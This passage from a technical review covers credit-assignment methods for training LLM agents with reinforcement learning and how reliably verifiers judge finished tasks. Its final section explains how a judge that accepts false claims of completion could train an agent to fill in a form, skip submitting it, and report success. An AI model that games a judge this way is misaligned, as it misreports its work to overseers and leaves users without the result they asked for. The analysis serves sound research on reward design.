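A developer can save the state at a chosen turn and start several new attempts from there, instead of waiting for a page to recur. The attempts share everything up to that turn, so any difference between them comes from what happens afterward. Tree-GRPO and Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization both use rollouts that branch from a shared beginning.

*RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to every turn, working from the last to the first. It runs one complete rollout and saves the state before each turn. It then restores the state before the final turn, makes several new attempts, and gives each attempt's output at that turn an advantage equal to the attempt's reward minus the average across the attempts. After updating the model, RTPO moves back one turn and repeats the process, using the updated model to play each attempt to the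 end. By the time RTPO scores an early action, the model has already trained on the later turns, so a late mistake is less likely to hide a good early choice.

RTPO would need $7 \times (30 + 29 + \dots + 1) = 3{,}255$ page loads to run seven new attempts from each of the 30 turns of the jacket exchange, compared with 240 for eight ordinary attempts.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to use a calculator and a search engine. Average accuracy on eight mathematics and question-answering benchmarks was 37.0 percent before training, 53.7 percent with GRPO, 57.7 percent with SeeUPO (a turn-level method) and 61.7 percent with RTPO. Better credit assignment explains only part of RTPO's lead. RTPO also trains on exactly the context that the agent saw, whereas the other methods trained on the full history even where the agent had seen a shortened one. When Li and colleagues removed that difference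 and compared credit assignment alone, RTPO averaged 79.1 percent on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 78.2 percent for Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization and 74.7 percent for Tree-GRPO.

Fresh attempts seemed to matter on GAIA, a set of research questions. When RTPO reused old continuations and corrected mathematically for their age, its accuracy was 23.3 percent, compared with 29.1 percent with fresh ones, a difference of six questions out of 103. On HLE, which has 2,096 questions, reusing old continuations made practically no difference.

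### Weighting credit by surprise

GiGPO adds the rollout's advantage and the page comparison in the same proportion at every turn. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the proportion according to how improbable the model found its own output. For each turn, its method, GACA, averages the negative log-probability of the output's tokens and divides by the average for the whole rollout. If the result is $c_t$, then

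$$\lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1)$$

$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,A_t^{\text{rollout}} + \lambda_t\,A_t^{\text{page}}$$

The page comparison provides three quarters of the credit for a turn of average surprise, and all of the credit for a turn at least twice as surprising as average. Rollout B's click on the wrong order would have an advantage of +0.43 if it was as surprising as the average turn, and +0.34 if it was at least twice as surprising.

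The reasoning is that an improbable output usually comes from a point where the agent might have acted differently, and comparing actions is most useful there. In a test on 64 ALFWorld states, two new outputs from the same state led to different actions 17.9 percent of the time at the more surprising turns and 10.4 percent at the less surprising ones. But the measure also covers the agent's written reasoning, so unusual wording can raise it even when the agent would almost certainly have taken the same action. CARL (criticality-aware agentic reinforcement learning) also builds on the idea that some actions are more critical than others.

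GACA's most useful evidence comes from a series of controls on ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Source of credit | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Rollout advantage only | 85.9 |
| Page comparison only | 84.6 |
| Best fixed mixture (half each) | 93.1 |
| GACA, with its weights shuffled among the turns | 88.5 |
| GACA | 96.9 |

Combining the two kinds of credit helped a lot, and so did putting the weights on the right turns. GACA's lead over the best fixed mixture is less certain, because each score comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run, chosen on the validation tasks, and separate runs of similar methods differ by a point or two.

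The method in the first row is close to plain GRPO, which reached only 72.8 percent in Feng and colleagues' experiments. Their runs stopped after 150 updates, while GACA's ran for 300. Longer training and the choice of the best checkpoint may account for much of the difference between the two scores, so comparing scores across papers isn't a reliable way to rank these methods.

### Letting the agent cite its own turns

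Two research agents rarely see identical screens, but they often find the same documents. *Self-Credit*, by Fangcong Yin and colleagues at Meta and two universities (2026), uses these shared documents to compare the agents' turns. A long search fills the model's context, so when the context reaches 16,384 tokens, the agent writes a summary and continues from that alone. The agent is also prompted to cite the few earlier turns that were decisive, usually two to five. It does this once more when it finishes, so that the last turns can be cited too.

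These citations are the agent's own opinion, and an agent could simply cite everything. Self-Credit therefore checks them against the other rollouts for the same question. Two searches match if the documents they returned overlap by at least 60 percent (the number in common divided by the number in either set). Two page visits match if they opened the same document. Each cited turn then gets a weight that multiplies its rollout's advantage:

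| Rollouts citing a matching turn | Weight if this rollout succeeded | Weight if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more successes, no failures | 2.5 | – |
| Two or more failures, no successes | – | 1.5, falling to 1 during training |
| Both successes and failures | 1 | 1 |
| Only this rollout | 1.5 | 1 |

Turns without a citation keep a weight of 1. In the group of eight jacket exchanges, a success has an advantage of +1.73 and a failure −0.58. If the search were cited in both successes and no failures, its advantage in each success would rise to +4.33. If it were also cited in a failure, its advantage in the successes would stay at +1.73. Early in training, if paging through the list were cited in two failures, its advantage in each would be −0.87. Because the weights are positive, they can't change the sign of an advantage. The good search in the failed exchange still gets −0.58, and a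 group with no successes still provides no signal.

Yin and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 747 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which requires an agent to find answers in a fixed collection of documents, and tested them on another 83:

| Method | Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| GRPO | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| GiGPO | 26.1 | 38.2 |
| SUPO (summaries, one score per rollout) | 32.1 | 36.9 |
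| ECHO (keeps selected turns and credits them in successes) | 32.1 | 41.4 |
| Self-Credit | 40.6 | 47.0 |

The gains over the untrained models are 37.0 and 36.2 points, but most of that improvement comes from reinforcement learning in general, since GRPO alone added 24.1 and 22.5 points. The gains over SUPO, which also writes summaries, are 8.5 and 10.1 points and are a better guide to the value of the credit assignment.

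Self-Credit beat the best competing method by 8.5 points with the smaller model and 5.6 with the larger one, or about seven and five of the 83 questions. With that many questions, a single score has a standard error of about 5 points. The trained models' scores are averages over three seeds, and Self-Credit's varied by only 0.7 and 2.1 points between seeds. But each seed was tested on the same questions, so that variation doesn't include the effect of which questions were chosen. Because all the methods were tested on the same questions, the differences between them are more reliable than the separate scores. With a Gemma model, Self-Credit also led by 4.9 points on GAIA and 4.7 on xBench-DeepSearch, another set of research questions. Self-Credit therefore probably has a real advantage, though its size is uncertain.

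The ablations support checking the agent's opinion against other rollouts. When Yin and colleagues skipped that check and gave extra credit to every cited turn in a success, the smaller model scored 28.9 percent, less than SUPO's 32.1. When they removed the extra penalty for repeated failures, it scored 26.5 percent and learned to keep searching without settling on an answer. Limiting the weights to cited turns also helped. The model scored 27.7 percent with the weights applied to all turns and 32.5 percent with them applied to random turns.

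### Live websites and lookalike pages

ALFWorld and WebShop return the same text whenever the agent is in the same state. On a live shop, a new advertisement or a changed recommendation can make two visits to the order list look different. If no states match, GiGPO becomes GRPO. Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar states instead of identical ones. But when Yin and colleagues ran GiGPO with similarity matching on research tasks, the agent scored 13.3 percent on GAIA, below both GRPO (34.3 percent) and the untrained model (23.4 percent). With loose matching, GiGPO may have compared turns that had little in common. Discounting may also have hurt, since a success 40 turns away is worth only 0.13 when $\gamma = 0.95$.

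Self-Credit avoids matching whole screens, but it needs a rule for deciding when two actions had the same effect. For search, the rule can compare document identifiers. A developer would have to write a different rule for clicks in an online shop.

Branching avoids the matching problem only if the developer can restore the shop's database as well as the text. That is possible on a private copy of the shop, but not on someone else's website. Where branching is possible, Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to measure how much their results vary by chance.

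Even a perfect match between pages can mislead. Suppose two rollouts show the same order page, but in one the agent has already submitted an exchange for a medium, which the page doesn't show. Both agents now choose large and confirm. The rollout without the earlier request ends with exactly one request and passes, while the other ends with two and fails. A comparison at that page gives the same correct-looking click a positive score in one rollout and a negative score in the other. Matching on a longer history would reveal the earlier request but leave fewer matches. Even the full history wouldn't show that another customer had bought the last large jacket between two attempts.

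## The case for working backwards from the known answer

During training, the developer often knows the right answer to a task, but a final score uses it only to check the agent's final answer. Supporters of working backwards argue that developers can also use the right answer to measure how much each turn helped. A turn that brings the agent closer to the right answer then earns credit even if a later mistake makes the final answer wrong.

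Most of these methods measure closeness by the probability that a language model assigns to the right answer after reading the rollout so far. Nobody has to label steps, train a critic or find two rollouts that reached the same page. The measure also provides a training signal when all eight rollouts in a group fail, since some will have come closer than others.

The approach suits research questions better than the jacket exchange, so suppose the customer asks which city the jacket's maker has its headquarters in. The right answer is Porto. The agent opens the order to find the brand, searches for it, and opens the company's website, which gives an address in Porto. It then opens a news article about a new office in Lisbon, answers "Lisbon" and fails. If other attempts succeeded, GRPO gives all four turns the same negative advantage, although only the last one did harm.

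### Rewarding information gain

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, introduced a method of this kind, IGPO. After each turn, the training code adds the right answer to the rollout, in the format that the agent uses for its final answer, and reads off the probability that the current policy gives to each token. The model doesn't have to generate anything. If the right answer $y^*$ has $J$ tokens and $S_t$ is the rollout up to and including turn $t$, the average log-probability is

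$$\ell_t = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log \pi_\theta(y^*_j \mid S_t, y^*_{<j})$$

and the turn earns the information gain, $\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}$. Suppose the average for "Porto" is −4 at the start, a probability of about 2 percent per token, and −3, or 5 percent, once the agent knows the brand. Opening the order then earns +1.

IGPO scales the gains and the final scores separately, each the way GRPO scales final scores. A turn's advantage is the sum of its own scaled gain, the scaled gains of all later turns and the scaled final score, so a search gets some credit for the page it led to. One pass through the model can score the answer after every turn, and the extra work slowed each training step by less than 0.02 percent.

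In tests with live Google search and up to 10 turns, a 7-billion-parameter model had an average F1 score of 60.2 across seven sets of questions with IGPO and 51.9 with GRPO. F1 measures the overlap in words between the agent's answer and the right one. A 3-billion-parameter model gained more, scoring 48.9 with IGPO and 32.3 with GRPO. That fits the argument, because a weaker agent more often fails every attempt in a group. Training on information gain without the final answer's score reached only 53.5 for the larger model and 34.6 for the smaller one, so most of the benefit came from combining the two.

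IGPO's results seem to depend on how well the model's probabilities reflect what it has read. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) reran it with a fixed document collection in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*. With Qwen3-8B, the agent answered 49.1 percent of questions exactly right, about the same as with a final score alone (49.5 percent). With a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had not been trained to follow instructions, it reached only 29.7 percent, compared with 45.5 percent for the final score. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a model's probabilities are mostly noise.

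IGPO also changed how the agent searched. On 2,000 further questions, the Qwen3-8B agent made three searches per question instead of two. Of the documents it found, 40 percent overlapped with earlier results, compared with 4 percent for the agent trained on the final score. Zhao and colleagues explain that when the final answer is wrong, the gains dominate the update and encourage the agent to keep searching.

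### TRACE

Under IGPO, the scoring model changes with every update. Before scaling, a gain of 0.1 also counts the same whether the model is nearly certain of the answer or has almost no idea. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, published in July, changed both. They score every rollout with a frozen copy of the model from which training started, and they measure each gain against the distance still to go. The remaining gap after turn $t$, and the value of the rollout so far, are

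$$d_t = -\ell_t + 0.1, \qquad V(S_t) = \log\frac{d_0}{d_t}$$

A turn earns the change in value, which is a temporal-difference error without a trained critic:

$$\delta_t = V(S_t) - V(S_{t-1}) = \log\frac{d_{t-1}}{d_t}$$

A turn that reduces the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 earns a reward of $\log 2 = 0.69$, while one that reduces it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02, even though both reduce it by 0.1. The smallest possible gap is 0.1, so the first turn raises the probability the model assigns to each token from about 90 percent to 100 percent.

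A search often returns only a list of links, and the answer becomes likely only once the agent opens one of them. TRACE therefore averages each turn's credit with the credit of the next two, giving less weight to later turns:

$$c_t = \frac{\delta_t + 0.8\,\delta_{t+1} + 0.64\,\delta_{t+2}}{1+0.8+0.64}$$

Near the end, the average covers only the turns that remain. For the question about the jacket's maker, with a starting log-probability of −4, the credit might be:

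| Turn | Log-probability afterwards | Raw gain | TRACE credit | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the order, learns the brand | −3.0 | +1.0 | +0.28 | +0.84 |
| 2. Searches for the brand | −2.9 | +0.1 | +0.03 | +0.45 |
| 3. Opens the company's website | −0.1 | +2.8 | +2.71 | +0.75 |
| 4. Opens the article about Lisbon | −1.0 | −0.9 | −1.70 | −1.70 |

The training code then combines this credit with GRPO's advantage for the final result, $A^{\text{out}}$:

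$$A_t = A^{\text{out}} + 0.2\,(c_t + b_t)$$

The term $b_t$ gives the last three tool calls an extra share of the final result. It is 1.6 times $A^{\text{out}}$ for the last call, 1.28 times for the second-to-last and about 1.02 times for the third-to-last.

If two of the eight attempts succeeded, the failed rollout has an outcome advantage of −0.58. Opening the order then gets −0.41 and opening the article gets −1.10. Training penalizes the good turn less than the bad one but still makes it less likely. The good turn would need a credit of about 2.9 to bring its advantage to zero. If all eight attempts failed, the outcome advantage is zero and the turns get +0.17, +0.09, +0.15 and −0.34, so training reinforces the useful turns of the failed rollout only in this second case.

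### How much TRACE helps

Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on synthetic questions about a fixed collection of documents. Each question required the agent to combine at least two documents, and a rollout could include up to 60 tool calls. The models had no initial training on demonstrations. The main test, BrowseComp-Plus, also uses a fixed collection. The average includes three tests on the open web: BrowseComp, GAIA and the Chinese-language xbench-DeepSearch.

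| Training | 4B, BrowseComp-Plus (%) | 4B, average of four tests (%) | 30B, BrowseComp-Plus (%) | 30B, average of four tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| GSPO (clips whole outputs instead of tokens) | 29.7 | 28.2 | 39.7 | 33.3 |
| GiGPO | 27.7 | 26.5 | 33.0 | 29.7 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 34.0 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

Most of the rise from 7.2 to 35.6 percent, and from 8.4 to 42.6, comes from reinforcement learning in general. GRPO alone added 22.8 and 28.0 points, and TRACE scored 5.6 and 6.2 points higher than GRPO. With 830 questions, the sampling error of a single score is about 1.7 points, so these margins are probably not just luck in the choice of questions. The larger model's 2.9-point lead over GSPO is less certain. Each score also comes from a single training run, and nobody has measured how much TRACE's results vary between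 runs.

The search skills carried over to the open web, where TRACE beat GRPO on all three tests with both models. With the larger model, TRACE scored 12.9 percent on BrowseComp, compared with 10.8 for GRPO, 52.0 on GAIA, compared with 45.6, and 45.0 on xbench-DeepSearch, compared with 37.0. Better credit assignment was still far from enough to match the best agents of that size, since Tongyi DeepResearch, which is equally large but was trained with a different pipeline, reached 43.4 percent on BrowseComp.

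Tao and colleagues tested the parts of the method with the smaller model on BrowseComp-Plus. Adding the raw gain to GRPO raised the score from 30.0 to 32.4 percent. Dividing the gain by the remaining gap raised it to 34.6 percent, and using the log ratio instead raised it to 35.5 percent. Scaling the gain seems to matter at least as much as adding it, and the choice between the last two formulas made little difference.

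Other settings can undo the benefit. Tripling the weight on turn credit raised the score from 33.6 to 35.6 percent, but larger weights lowered it to 34.5 and then 31.1 percent. With the longest look-ahead, the agent scored 28.9 percent, lower than with GRPO alone. Credit that reaches too far back rewards a turn for unrelated later progress.

The choice of scoring model mattered less. When Tao and colleagues replaced the frozen copy of the untrained model with a checkpoint from after 200 updates, the score hardly changed, at 36.1 percent compared with 35.6. There was reason to doubt the frozen copy, since *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) warns that a value function learned for one policy may not be a valid reward for another.

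### What the credits add up to

Without the look-ahead, TRACE's credits telescope to $V(S_T) - V(S_0)$, which equals the final value $V(S_T)$ because $V(S_0)$ is zero. An agent earns no extra credit by opening the same page repeatedly, because the gap ends up unchanged.

This resembles potential-based shaping, but the theorem that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged also requires the potential to be zero when the rollout ends. TRACE never subtracts the final value, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that its rewards preserve the best policy. The failed rollout about the jacket's maker keeps a total credit of 1.32, and it would have kept 3.02 if the agent had stopped at the company's website and still answered "Lisbon". An agent can therefore earn credit for gathering evidence even if it then ignores that evidence.

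The danger is limited in practice because the total in this example can't exceed $\log(4.1/0.1) = 3.7$, however many pages the agent opens, and the final result has five times the weight of the turn credit. The look-ahead and the extra share for the last turns also mean that the sum is no longer exact, which Tao and colleagues accept in exchange for giving early turns more of the credit.

*CIGPO* (2026), a related method, also rewards each turn for its information gain. Over 3,972 rollouts, total gain averaged 4.06 when the answer was correct and 2.10 when it was wrong, so failed rollouts still collected about half as much credit as successful ones. Higher gain is clearly associated with success, though the paper cautions that easier questions may explain part of the difference.

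*TIPS* (Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses potential-based shaping and bases the potential on the probability that a teacher model assigns to the right answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the average share of exactly right answers by 11.8 percent relative to PPO. *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) adds information gain to on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's probabilities on the student's own rollouts.

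### Hindsight credit

A method can also start from the result and ask how likely the agent was to have taken a certain action, given that it succeeded. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, developed this idea before language model agents existed. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and let $h(a \mid s, \text{success})$ be the same probability among the rollouts that succeeded. By Bayes' rule,

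$$\frac{h(a\mid s,\text{success})}{\pi(a\mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)}$$

In the group of eight jacket exchanges, four rollouts searched the order list, including both that succeeded. The probability of searching was 0.5 overall and 1 among the successes, so the ratio is 2. The right-hand side is also 2, because searching raised the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.5. The ratio is 1 for a choice that makes no difference.

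If the rollout ends with a total reward of $z$, the action's credit is

$$A = \left(1 - \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{h(a\mid s,z)}\right) z$$

The search gets a credit of 0.5 in each success and 0 in each failure, where $z$ is 0. The good search in the exchange that failed at turn 27 therefore no longer gets GRPO's −0.58. Averaged over the four rollouts that searched, the credit is 0.25, which is how much searching raises the chance of success above the agent's average. Routine turns always get zero, as they would with a perfect critic. These results require an accurate $h$, which Harutyunyan and colleagues estimate by training a separate model to predict actions from results.

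*TreeHCA* (2026) connects this theory with information gain. It treats the gain in the right answer's log-probability as an estimate of the log of the ratio. When a turn has a negative score, the method returns to the point before it and collects alternatives.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, avoid training a second model. Their method, HCAPO, puts the successful result into the agent's own prompt and measures how probable the agent's earlier actions look with that knowledge:

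1. For each turn, average the log-probabilities of the action's tokens given the successful result, divide by 5 to soften the differences, and take the exponential.
2. Divide by the average of these numbers over the whole rollout, and limit the result to between 0.8 and 1.2.
3. Multiply by the final reward, discounted by 5 percent for every turn until the end.
4. Compare the product with the rest of the group and add it to GRPO's advantage. In a successful rollout, drop the addition if it is negative.

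The second step departs from the theory. Bayes' rule compares the probability of the same action with and without knowledge of the result, while HCAPO compares different actions in one rollout. Suppose the agent would click "confirm" with probability 0.99 whether or not it knew the result, but knowing that the rollout succeeded raises the probability of a clever search from 0.2 to 0.6. The true ratios are 1 for the click and 3 for the search, so the search should get the credit. If these were the only two turns, HCAPO's ratios would be about 1.05 for the click and 0.95 for the search. The method can therefore reward obvious actions more than decisive ones.

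HCAPO doesn't credit good turns in failed rollouts either. A failed rollout's final reward is 0, so all its turns get the same value, which is below the group's average whenever another rollout succeeded. If all rollouts fail, the hindsight term is zero for every turn.

Even so, HCAPO outperformed GRPO with a 7-billion-parameter model, succeeding on 91.4 percent of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8 percent of WebShop tasks, compared with 77.6 and 66.1 percent for GRPO. GiGPO's scores in Feng and colleagues' experiments were close enough to HCAPO's that chance could explain the differences. Tan and colleagues took these comparison scores from earlier papers and kept the same settings. Averaging each turn's value with the next turn's raised HCAPO's success rate on ALFWorld to 96.9 percent, but the same change added only 0.2 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

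It is unclear how much of the gain comes from hindsight. Raising the weight of the new term from 0 to 1 increased the smaller model's success rate on ALFWorld from 72.8 to 87.0 percent, but the term also contains the discount, which favors short successful rollouts. Over 10 turns, the discount reduces a reward to 60 percent of its value, a larger effect than the hindsight ratio can have within its limits of 0.8 and 1.2. On WebShop, the average rollout fell to 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO, but the discount alone would be expected to shorten rollouts. A test with every hindsight ratio set to 1 would separate the two effects.

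### When the right answer is a poor guide

Many interface tasks have no short answer to predict. The jacket exchange, for example, ends with a record in the shop's database. If a developer wrote that record out as "exchange request: jacket, large", a language model could predict the text from the customer's instruction alone, before the agent has clicked on anything. That would leave hardly any information to gain, however well the agent worked. HCAPO avoids this problem by measuring the probability of the agent's actions instead.

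Tao and colleagues name long and open-ended outputs as the main limit of their method. A software agent may have to change several files, and many different patches can fix the same bug, so the probability of one reference patch is a poor measure of progress. They suggest using tests that the developer can run on unfinished work, or subgoals that a program can check, which would bring the method closer to judging every step.

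*InfoPO* (2026) rewards turns without using the correct answer. It hides the environment's response to a turn and measures how much the agent's next action changes. A larger change earns the turn a larger reward, which gets extra weight when the final scores in a group barely differ. This can encourage an agent to ask a customer useful questions, but a misleading page can also change the next action, so the reward doesn't distinguish progress from confusion.

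Even a short reference answer can be too narrow. One of IGPO's training questions was "Who is the author of Childhood?", and several books have that title. When the agent found Nathalie Sarraute, who wrote one of them, IGPO penalized the turn by 0.81 because the reference answer named someone else. Wang and colleagues found that IGPO scored below GRPO on about 3.6 percent of test questions, which they attribute mainly to ambiguous training examples like this one. Such examples affect GRPO too, but IGPO repeats the scoring error at every turn.

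A more general problem is that these methods reward a turn for making the right answer predictable, whether or not it finds evidence for that answer. A page may make the answer predictable just by mentioning Porto, and an agent gets little credit for checking an answer it has already seen. In one successful rollout that Tao and colleagues describe, the agent's first search returned the careers page of the right company, Air Georgian, and earned about 90 percent of the rollout's credit. Opening the page and checking it for the year in the question earned most of the rest.

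The model may also know the answer before it searches. Of Zhao and colleagues' 9,000 training questions, 3,321 had supporting documents missing from the collection, yet an agent trained on the final score answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once. A final score gives such answers full reward. Rewarding information gain partly avoids this, because searching adds little to the probability of an answer the model already knows. TRACE's scaling makes this less effective, since an agent that goes from 90 percent sure to certain earns 0.69, more than twice what the agent earned for learning the jacket's brand.

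Wang and colleagues tested for unsupported answers directly. They took questions that both the IGPO and GRPO agents had answered correctly, removed the final answers, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to work them out from the remaining reasoning. With the 7-billion-parameter agents, Gemini succeeded in 92.0 percent of cases for IGPO and 89.0 percent for GRPO. IGPO therefore seems to have produced slightly fewer unsupported answers than GRPO, although Gemini still couldn't recover the answer in 8 percent of the IGPO cases.

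## Can the finished task be judged reliably?

Almost every method described so far depends on a verifier to judge the finished rollout. The verifier can mistakenly accept a failure (a false positive) or reject a success (a false negative). Researchers usually report precision, the share of accepted rollouts that succeeded, and recall, the share of successful rollouts that the verifier accepted.

### Programs that inspect the final state

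A program can check the jacket exchange by reading the shop's database afterward. This takes almost no compute, and the result doesn't depend on what the agent claims to have done. Writing such programs takes much more work, because someone has to anticipate every acceptable end state of every task.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared expert labels for 1,302 rollouts from five web benchmarks with the results of the benchmarks' own grading programs. The programs had a precision of 83.8 percent but a recall of only 55.9 percent, so they rejected almost half of the real successes. In one task, the agent had to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The program accepted only the exact text "Acadia National Park", so it rejected the same answer written as a full sentence.

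The programs that check desktop tasks seem to be better. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks and checked the official verdicts by hand. Every accepted rollout was a real success. But two reviewers agreed that 34 of the rejected rollouts, about a fifth, had also succeeded. In one, the agent had changed Chrome's language to Korean with a shell command instead of through the menus. In another, it had named a photo "Mount Huashan.jpg", which wasn't on the program's list of valid names, though "Mount Hua.jpg" was.

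Grading mistakes like the one about Chrome hide progress and also change what an agent learns. An agent that uses the shell for that task is marked as failing every time, so training teaches it to use the menus.

Programs also miss whatever their authors didn't think to check. The customer asked the agent to leave the rest of the order alone, but a program that only counts exchange requests would pass an agent that also canceled a pair of trousers.

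Developers are trying to automate the writing of programs that check finished tasks. *OpenComputer* (2026) describes generated Python modules that report an application's state, including files, preferences and browsing history. Any function that fails its tests is repaired repeatedly, since an unstable checker would produce misleading rewards. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes copying websites so that a program can query the copy's database. Both methods need an environment that the developer controls, and an outside developer can't, for example, query the database of a live shop.

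### Models that read the rollout

When no program can check whether a task was completed, developers have a model judge it from the record of the rollout. WebRL, a 2024 system for training web agents, uses a judge trained for this purpose, which *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) presents as a remedy for sparse feedback on changing websites. *AutoGLM* (2024), from WebRL's developers, explains that when the agent fails an instruction, the system rewrites it into simpler and more complicated versions, which a critic model filters for the next round of training.

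In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) used a model both to write the tasks and to judge the rollouts. The judge sees all the screenshots but not the agent's own words, which may describe a success that didn't happen. They query it several times and decide by majority or unanimous vote. Training raised the OSWorld success rates of two 7-billion-parameter agents by 14 and 63 percent relative to their starting points. Because the judge needs no official labels, the agent can also practice on the benchmark's test tasks, so these gains may partly reflect familiarity with the test.

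Judging every rollout with a large model is expensive. *OpenWebRL* (2026) used GPT-4.1 as its default judge, then trained an 8-billion-parameter replacement on 12,500 rollouts that GPT-4.1 had labeled. SEAgent, a 2025 system for computer use, trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 860 rollouts from 43 Chrome tasks.

Of the 12 judges that Lù and colleagues tested on their web rollouts, the most precise, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8 percent and a recall of 83.1 percent. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports that a stricter judge, WebJudge with OpenAI's o4-mini, reached 82.0 percent precision and 47.8 percent recall on the same benchmark. The official programs perform similarly and also often reject real successes.

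*CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) did the same for the desktop, with 272 rollouts labeled by people. The best single judge, the open model GLM-4.5V, had 82.9 percent precision and 77.0 percent recall. SEAgent's judge had 70.0 percent precision but only 20.1 percent recall, so about four in five successful rollouts would go unrewarded. Its overall accuracy was slightly below that of the model it was built from, which the team attributes to the narrow range of training tasks.

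When three judges, each a different combination of model and prompt, all had to agree, precision rose to 89.8 percent, but recall fell to 56.8 percent and about a third of the rollouts got no verdict. The team did not test this method in training.

### When most rewards go to failures

These precision figures don't carry over to training, because they depend on how often the agent succeeds. If the agent's true success rate is $p$, and the judge accepts a share $a$ of successes and a share $f$ of failures, then

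$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of successful rollouts and 20 percent of failed ones, and the agent succeeds 10 percent of the time. Out of 100 rollouts, the judge accepts 9 of the 10 successes and 18 of the 90 failures, so only one third of the 27 accepted rollouts are real successes. With the same judge, that share would be 82 percent if the agent succeeded half the time and 8 percent if it succeeded 2 percent of the time.

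CUARewardBench contains 139 successes and 133 failures, a much higher share of successes than an agent achieves early in training on hard tasks. If only 10 percent of attempts succeeded, the judge in the example could accept only about 1 percent of failures for 90 percent of its acceptances to be correct.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, came close to that with a system called the Universal Verifier. A model first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's actions don't influence them. It then scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the few most relevant to each. A separate pass looks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in the cart.

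The table shows the formula's results for several judges. The web figures come from 140 rollouts that Rosset and colleagues labeled, except those in the last row, which come from 106 rollouts that outside annotators labeled.

| Judge | Successes accepted (%) | Failures accepted (%) | Precision if 10% of rollouts succeed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent's judge, desktop | 20.1 | 9.0 | 20 |
| GLM-4.5V, desktop | 77.0 | 16.5 | 34 |
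| Three judges, unanimous, desktop | 56.8 | 6.8 | 48 |
| WebVoyager's judge (GPT-4o), web | 76 | 45 | 16 |
| WebJudge (o4-mini), web | 67 | 22 | 25 |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2), web | 68 | 1 | 88 |
| Universal Verifier, second web set | 69 | 8 | 49 |

The 88 percent figure rests on so few rollouts that one more wrong acceptance would lower it a lot. The Universal Verifier's lead doesn't come only from a newer model. When Rosset and colleagues gave WebVoyager's judge the same model, GPT-5.2, the judge mostly became stricter. It accepted 10 percent of failures instead of 45 percent, but it also rejected 44 percent of successes instead of 24 percent.

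The human labels are uncertain too. After reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, annotators changed 16.6 percent of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They may have noticed real mistakes or deferred to a confident explanation. Rosset and colleagues also reviewed 30 rollouts that AgentRewardBench's expert annotators had labeled as successes and considered eight to be failures. Some of a judge's measured error is therefore disagreement about what counts as completing the task.

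For GRPO, false positives do the most damage while successes are rare. A group of eight rollouts with no success should leave the policy unchanged, but a judge that accepts 20 percent of failures will accept at least one rollout in 83 percent of such groups. If it accepts exactly one, that failed rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible for a group of eight. If a group has two successes and the judge accepts only one of them, the rejected success gets an advantage of only −0.38.

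This fits Yang and colleagues' report that false positives hurt their training more than false negatives. But as the agent improves, false negatives become the more harmful error. When all eight rollouts succeed and the judge rejects one, the rejected success gets an advantage of −2.65. Agents that already complete most of their training tasks therefore need a verifier with high recall, and the official programs are weak on recall.

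### Random mistakes and mistakes the agent can cause

A judge that is wrong in two thirds of its acceptances can still train an agent, provided its mistakes are pure chance. If it accepts every success with probability $a$ and every failure with probability $f$, whatever the agent did, the expected reward is

$$E[R] = f + (a-f)\,p$$

The expected reward rises whenever the true success rate $p$ rises. If the judge passes 90 percent of successes and 20 percent of failures, ten more points of real success add seven points of reward. Before any division by the group's standard deviation, the average update keeps its direction but shrinks by 30 percent. The verdicts also become noisier. At a 10 percent success rate, the smaller update and the added noise together mean that it takes roughly four and a half times as many rollouts to get an update as precise as one from a perfect judge. This slows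 training but doesn't prevent it, which may be why UI-TARS-2 improved with a judge that passed failures fairly often.

The calculation fails if something the agent does makes the judge more likely to err. Suppose the judge accepts half of the exchanges in which the agent fills in the form, never submits it, and reports that the exchange is complete. An honest attempt with a 10 percent chance of success earns 0.27 on average, while the false report earns 0.5. Training will make the false report more common, and the measured reward will rise as real success falls to zero. A judge's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe to train on, because a judge that is rarely wrong, but always wrong about the same easily repeated behavior, can be worse than one that makes more errors at random.

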